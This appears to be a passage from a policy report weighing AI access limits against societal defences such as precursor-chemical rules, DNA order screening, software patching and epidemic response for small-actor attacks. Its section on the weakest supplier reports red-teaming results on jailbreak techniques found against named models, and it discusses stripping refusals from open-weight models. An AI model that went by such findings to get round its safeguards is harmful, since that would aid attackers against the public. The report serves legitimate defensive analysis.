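The table combines this evidence with the cases from earlier sections. Entries marked (j) are judgements without direct evidence.

| Measure | Impulsive person | Persistent amateur | Profit-seeking criminal | Trained expert | Organised group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Often work, but less so for knives and guns | Slow him: GAO's professional investigators needed under 12 hours | Slow him: 40 minutes in the Mexican case | Little effect, he needs less help (j) | Little effect: trainers taught Boko Haram ways around them |
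| Monitoring and bans | Little effect, he asks too few questions (j) | Can find him, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker came back | Some effect: Anthropic banned 832 accounts, but nobody knows how many returned | Little effect, his questions look like work (j) | Little effect, it can switch accounts (j) |
| Identity checks | Little effect (j) | Make a ban last longer (j) | Some effect, until he buys a false identity (j) | Little effect, he passes (j) | Little effect, a supporter can pass (j) |
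| Vetted access | Little effect, he seldom needs advanced help (j) | Strong effect on hacking: 2% of requests completed in Blue, 95% in Red | Strong effect, on the same figures | Fails if he is on the list, as Ivins might have been | Some effect, unless a member gets in (j) |
| Later release | Postpones help (j) | Postpones help (j) | Postpones help (j) | Postpones help (j) | Postpones help (j) |
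| Removing training material | Little effect (j) | Some effect, mostly in biology (j) | Little effect: Kimi still scored 81% | Little effect, he knows the material (j) | Little effect, it can supply documents (j) |

Limits on access to AI do the most to stop persistent amateurs. Impulsive attackers often need only a kitchen knife, and trained experts gain less from AI. Organised groups get around most limits, but they are easier for informants to find than a person working alone.

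### The weakest supplier

All of this assumes the attacker uses a company that takes such measures. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' main models in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They looked for techniques that reliably got past a model's safeguards across a whole subject, such as explosives or hacking. Automated search found 63 for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Experts who guided the search found hundreds more. Neither approach found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

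Timm and colleagues left out techniques that adapt to a model's responses, so a clean result does not mean that a model is secure. The weaker results do show what a company could fix, since the defences are public and rivals already use them. Grok had improved in one respect, as experts had found ten such techniques in biology for the previous version and none for Grok 4.5.

The effect of one company with weak safeguards depends on whether attackers try several services. Suppose two of four services stop 99% of dangerous requests and the other two stop 30%. One attacker picks a service at random and gives up if it refuses, while another tries all four.

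| | Gets help from one service | Gets help after trying all four |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 36% | 91% |
| The two strong services become perfect | 35% | 91% |
| One weak service becomes strong | 18% | 71% |
| Both weak services become strong | 1% | 4% |

When companies with strong protections strengthen them further, it hardly affects a person who is willing to try other companies' models. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. It argued that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and it now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google writes that its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations take similar ones.

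OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. This reasoning is sound for people who try several services, but not for people who use only one. If the two strong services in the example weakened their safeguards to match the weak ones, the share of one-service users who got help would rise from 36% to 70%. Some people do stay with one service, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did when she returned to the company that had banned her.

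A published safety framework doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with frameworks. The list includes Google and xAI, which makes Grok, but not Moonshot or the other leading Chinese developers.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a hole in the model's safeguards for every user at once. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded and can strip out the refusals. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, altered models complied with nearly every request. Restoring material that was left out of the training data is harder, so Moonshot's method is more useful for open-weight models than its modest result suggests. Moonshot published Kimi's files on 4 November 2026, and a month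 later Kimi was the leading open-weight model, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones, while Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months. These are estimates of general ability, so the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

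The delay is useful mainly because it gives defenders time. If it held off Righetti's AI scenario for six months, it would prevent only about 0.09 attempts to start an epidemic in total, and the yearly rate would then be as high as it would have been without the delay.

In software, that time can let defenders fix many flaws before an open-weight model can find them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 serious flaws in the core of one popular operating system, and Google has fixed a flaw the model found in Chrome. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, 35% are left for an open-weight model to find after three months, and 6% after eight months.

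A software fix protects only people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look for the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A hospital that installs updates a month late is exposed to such attacks for that month.

A few extra months help defenders much less in biology, where new defences such as vaccines usually take longer to prepare than a software update. The remaining obstacles for attackers are mostly physical. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

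### What lawmakers ask

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI (2026) says its compliance document covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The first two categories include misuse by small actors, because the code requires companies to assess and reduce the risk that a model greatly lowers the barriers for malicious people. The code suggests measures such as filtering training data, giving access only to vetted users and holding back downloadable files at first. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

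OpenAI's document also covers a California law on frontier AI. The law sets a far lower threshold than OpenAI's own, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But when an AI helps a human attacker, the law counts only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Oklahoma City bombing killed enough people to meet the threshold, but help with it would not have counted because the bomb was a conventional explosive.

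Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. That liability does not seem to address users who mean harm.

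These rules mainly apply to developers, so they would affect small actors indirectly, by improving or blocking the weakest American services. They couldn't recall an open-weight model that a foreign company had already published. Timing is a problem too, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, at least twice as long as the estimated lag of open-weight models.

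## What protects the public when the attacker cannot be found in advance?

Defences that work against any attacker can protect the public without anyone having to pick out one planner among a million harmless people. They lower an attacker's chance of success or limit the damage when he succeeds. A shop that refuses to sell a dangerous chemical to the public doesn't need to know which customer is planning a bombing, and a surgeon doesn't need to know why somebody stabbed her patient. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy it afterwards, and the same categories suit attacks without AI.

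### Chemicals for home-made bombs

Many of the deadliest recent attacks in Europe involved explosives made from chemicals with ordinary uses. Since September 2014, EU law has limited the public's access to the riskiest of these explosives precursors and required sellers to report suspicious purchases. Before that, only three member states had laws aimed at these precursors.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) found that the public had less access than before. A check of large online shops turned up virtually no restricted products, although the sample was too small to represent the market. Many sellers had switched to other substances without significant losses. Yet attacks with home-made explosives had increased, and the Commission counted at least 195 deaths in such attacks between November 2015 and May 2017. (That total includes the Paris attacks, in which gunmen killed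 most of the victims.)

The increase doesn't show that the rules failed. If they stopped half of all would-be bombers while the number of would-be bombers tripled, attacks would still rise by 50%. Islamic State was directing a campaign in Europe in those years, and some countries had only recently started applying the rules. The Commission admitted that it lacked the data to measure the rules' effect.

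Stricter EU rules have applied since February 2021. EUbusiness reported that they restrict two more chemicals and require anyone who wants a licence to buy restricted substances to pass a security screening, including a criminal record check. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 17 countries that ban sales to the public and eight that license at least some of them. The Las Vegas bomber had no criminal record, so he might have passed the screening. In any case, he used fireworks and fuel. An evaluation of the EU's separate fireworks law found that unauthorised buyers could easily get powerful professional fireworks.

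The burden on honest people seems modest, because weaker versions of most household products work just as well. A hobbyist who needs the strong version has to get a licence or, in most countries, do without.

Some attackers switch to other means. The European Commission reported in 2026 that terrorists were also turning to knives and vehicles. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on combating firearms trafficking and other firearms-related offences* (2026) describes home manufacture from digital blueprints as a growing source of untraceable guns. Drug makers now use "designer precursors", chemicals with almost no legitimate use that are not on the controlled lists, according to the European Commission's *Commission cracks down chemical supply behind illegal drugs production*. A drug gang has chemists and a steady income to pay for workarounds. A lone actor who can't get bomb-making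 chemicals is more likely to pick up a knife, which usually kills fewer people than a bomb.

### Orders for DNA

Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. These companies are therefore a chokepoint for anyone who wants to build a dangerous virus, much as a few banks were for sellers of goods advertised by spam. A company can screen an order by comparing the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. In the United States, this screening was voluntary for years.

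On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening compulsory for part of the market. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Desktop machines that print DNA must not run any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, and the penalties include up to five years without federal funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

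It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, the buyers a threat model of small actors would start with. Most of the scientists it does cover have an employer, a biosafety officer and a grant they could lose. They also resemble Righetti's PhDs, whose share of the danger falls to a tenth once AI helps everyone else.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives three specialists' views on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects it to make misuse harder but thinks the rule on sequence length leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States. It also leaves out the many desktop machines already in use, and pathogens can be altered without made-to-order DNA.

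Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, a person who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting what he ordered. Otherwise he is refused and reported to the authorities. If he knows which suppliers don't screen, he can order from one of them and succeed every time.

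Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The American policy makes this harder because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, so anyone can work out which ones aren't. Some uncertified suppliers may screen orders anyway, but an attacker would know to try the uncertified ones first.

Suppliers pay for screening, and those that serve only private customers have little reason to do so. NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, which would stop less careful rivals from undercutting them. Bills in both houses of Congress would create such a law. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that these requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to Americans.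 Legitimate researchers mainly face delays and paperwork, and Monrad and colleagues make cheap, easy access for them a separate target.

### Repairs, backups and doors

In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. All the infected trusts were running unpatched or outdated versions of Windows. The patch would have protected them no matter who released the worm.

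AI can now do much of the work of finding and fixing software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched widely used software for flaws the organisers had planted. The systems found 77% of the flaws and fixed 61%, at an average cost of about $150 per task, and models have improved a great deal since. But fixes may never reach some devices, such as hospital scanners that run on software their makers no longer update.

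Backups limit the damage from an intrusion that succeeds. In a 2024 Sophos survey of organisations hit by ransomware, 67% of those whose backups the attackers had damaged paid the ransom, compared with 36% of those whose backups survived. Organisations that protect their backups are probably better prepared in other ways too, so backups may not explain the whole gap. Backups also don't help when attackers threaten to publish stolen files.

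Guards and searches can stop an attacker at the door. On 13 November 2015, three suicide bombers failed to get into the Stade de France near Paris, where about 80,000 people were watching a football match, and killed one person outside. The same night, gunmen from the same network killed 90 people at the Bataclan concert hall. But a checkpoint can leave a crowd exposed outside it. The Manchester Arena bomber waited in the foyer, outside the ticket checks, and killed 22 people as the audience came out.

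After the Manchester Arena bombing, campaigners pressed for a law on protecting venues, and Britain passed one in 2025. Once it takes effect, places that expect 200 people or more will need a plan for responding to an attack, and those that expect 800 or more will also have to make themselves harder to attack. The government estimated the cost at a few hundred pounds a year for a smaller venue and about £5,000 for a large one. The European Commission is considering a similar "commitment to protect" for operators of public spaces. The dance class in Southport would have been far too small for the British law to cover, and governments cannot guard every gathering of that size.

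### After the attack

Good emergency care can save many of the injured. The two bombs at the Boston Marathon in 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, but everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Boston had medical tents at the finish line and several major trauma centres nearby. The public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing found that one of the 22 victims would probably have survived with a better emergency response.

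The same care helps victims of ordinary violence. The sociologist Anthony Harris and colleagues estimated in 2002 that without the medical progress made since 1960, the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 murders a year instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Their figures probably overstate the effect because they rely on police records of assaults, which became more complete over the period, but medical progress almost certainly did reduce the number of murders.

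An epidemic is different because the harm keeps growing after the attack. Suppose an outbreak starts with one person and doubles every four days until health authorities respond, then every 20 days after that.

| Response begins | Infected by then | Infected by day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 32 | About 500 |
| Day 40 | About 1,000 | About 8,000 |
| Day 60 | About 33,000 | About 130,000 |
| Never | | About 34 million |

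In this example, each 20-day delay in the response means 16 times as many people are infected by day 100. Routinely testing sewage or hospital patients for unfamiliar viruses can therefore prevent many infections, even if it speeds up the response by only a week or two.

Vaccines take longer. Regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year. A later study estimated that having vaccines ready within 100 days, the goal of the international vaccine fund CEPI, would have saved about 8 million more lives. Even so, an unchecked epidemic in the example would infect 34 million people before a 100-day vaccine arrived.

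Taxpayers pay most of the cost of this kind of preparation, and that cost doesn't depend on how many people want to start an epidemic. Sewage testing and faster vaccines also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they can be worth buying even if Righetti's estimates of the rate of attempted attacks are forty times too high. For this reason, Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness.

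*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), combines prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience in a single strategy against biological threats. Good preparation might discourage an attacker who wants a catastrophe but expects only a contained outbreak. It would do less to discourage someone satisfied with fear and publicity.

### Bostrom's urn

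All these defences allow some attacks to succeed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if society could not tolerate even one success. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

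The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. If people could make them at home from common materials, governments would have no scarce material to control, and sooner or later somebody would destroy a city.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

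- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- Countries cannot reliably cooperate to solve serious global problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

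Bostrom considers four possible protections: holding back dangerous technology, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and strong global governance. He doubts that education or better mental health care could do enough against a very easy weapon, because the few people who still wanted to use it could. To show what preventive policing might require, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He does not propose building it now, and he acknowledges that it could make tyranny more likely.

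The policing would have to be nearly perfect. At Righetti's baseline rates, 2.6 people a year would try to start an epidemic. If each of them could destroy a city instead, a city would be destroyed about every four years even if 90% of them were stopped, and about every 38 years if 99% were stopped.

Critics can object to the power this would give to governments. Officials who could watch everyone could also find every opponent, and a government with such a system might never lose power. In the past century, governments have killed far more people than lone actors, so a modest increase in the risk of lasting tyranny could outweigh a large decrease in the risk from individuals.

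Another objection to mass surveillance is that it wouldn't work. A single country that refused to take part could shelter attackers, and software that watched eight billion people all day would raise enormous numbers of false alarms. This objection will probably weaken as AI makes surveillance cheaper and more accurate, but the same progress would make surveillance easier to abuse.

The premise is also open to doubt. No known technology lets one person with common materials destroy a city, and new technologies often strengthen defenders too. Bostrom would reply, correctly, that the absence of such a technology so far is little evidence about whether one will appear. But that leaves the probability unknown, which is a weak reason to accept a certain and very large loss of privacy. His argument is strongest as a claim about what would follow if such a weapon appeared.

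### When is resilience enough?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable AI models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning the models and limiting their spread. They call resilience the "most neglected" defence and want it to be central to a broad portfolio of defences. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* makes a similar case and notes that safeguards are not compulsory.

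The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the downsides of such intervention. It also discusses ways to improve resilience without extraordinary intervention, and why governments have been reluctant to pay for them. Part of the reason may be that successful preparation is hard to see, since no one can name the patients who would have died if a hospital had been less prepared.

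Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society. The same limit applies to defences. Hospitals that took more than two months to install a free software patch in 2017 will have difficulty keeping up with AI systems that discover hundreds of flaws.

How well resilience protects the public depends on how fast the harm grows compared with the response. A stabbing or a bombing is over within minutes and doesn't spread, and better doors and ambulances reduce the toll of the next one. Ransomware does its damage over days or weeks, and a company with good backups can usually recover. A computer worm spreads much faster than people can respond, so the defence has to be in place beforehand, but the machines can be restored.

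Resilience may come too late against a pathogen that spreads quickly and quietly, because thousands of people may be infected by the time doctors notice it, and deaths can't be undone. It is worth spending more and accepting more inconvenience to stop such an attack earlier.

Protecting the public doesn't yet require watching everyone. Bostrom's hypothetical easy-to-make weapon has no chokepoint, but someone trying to make a virus today usually needs DNA from a limited number of companies. Screening those companies' orders affects far fewer people than making everyone wear a camera, though it won't catch someone who obtains a pathogen another way. The most obvious improvement would be to extend screening to the private buyers and foreign suppliers that the American policy leaves out.
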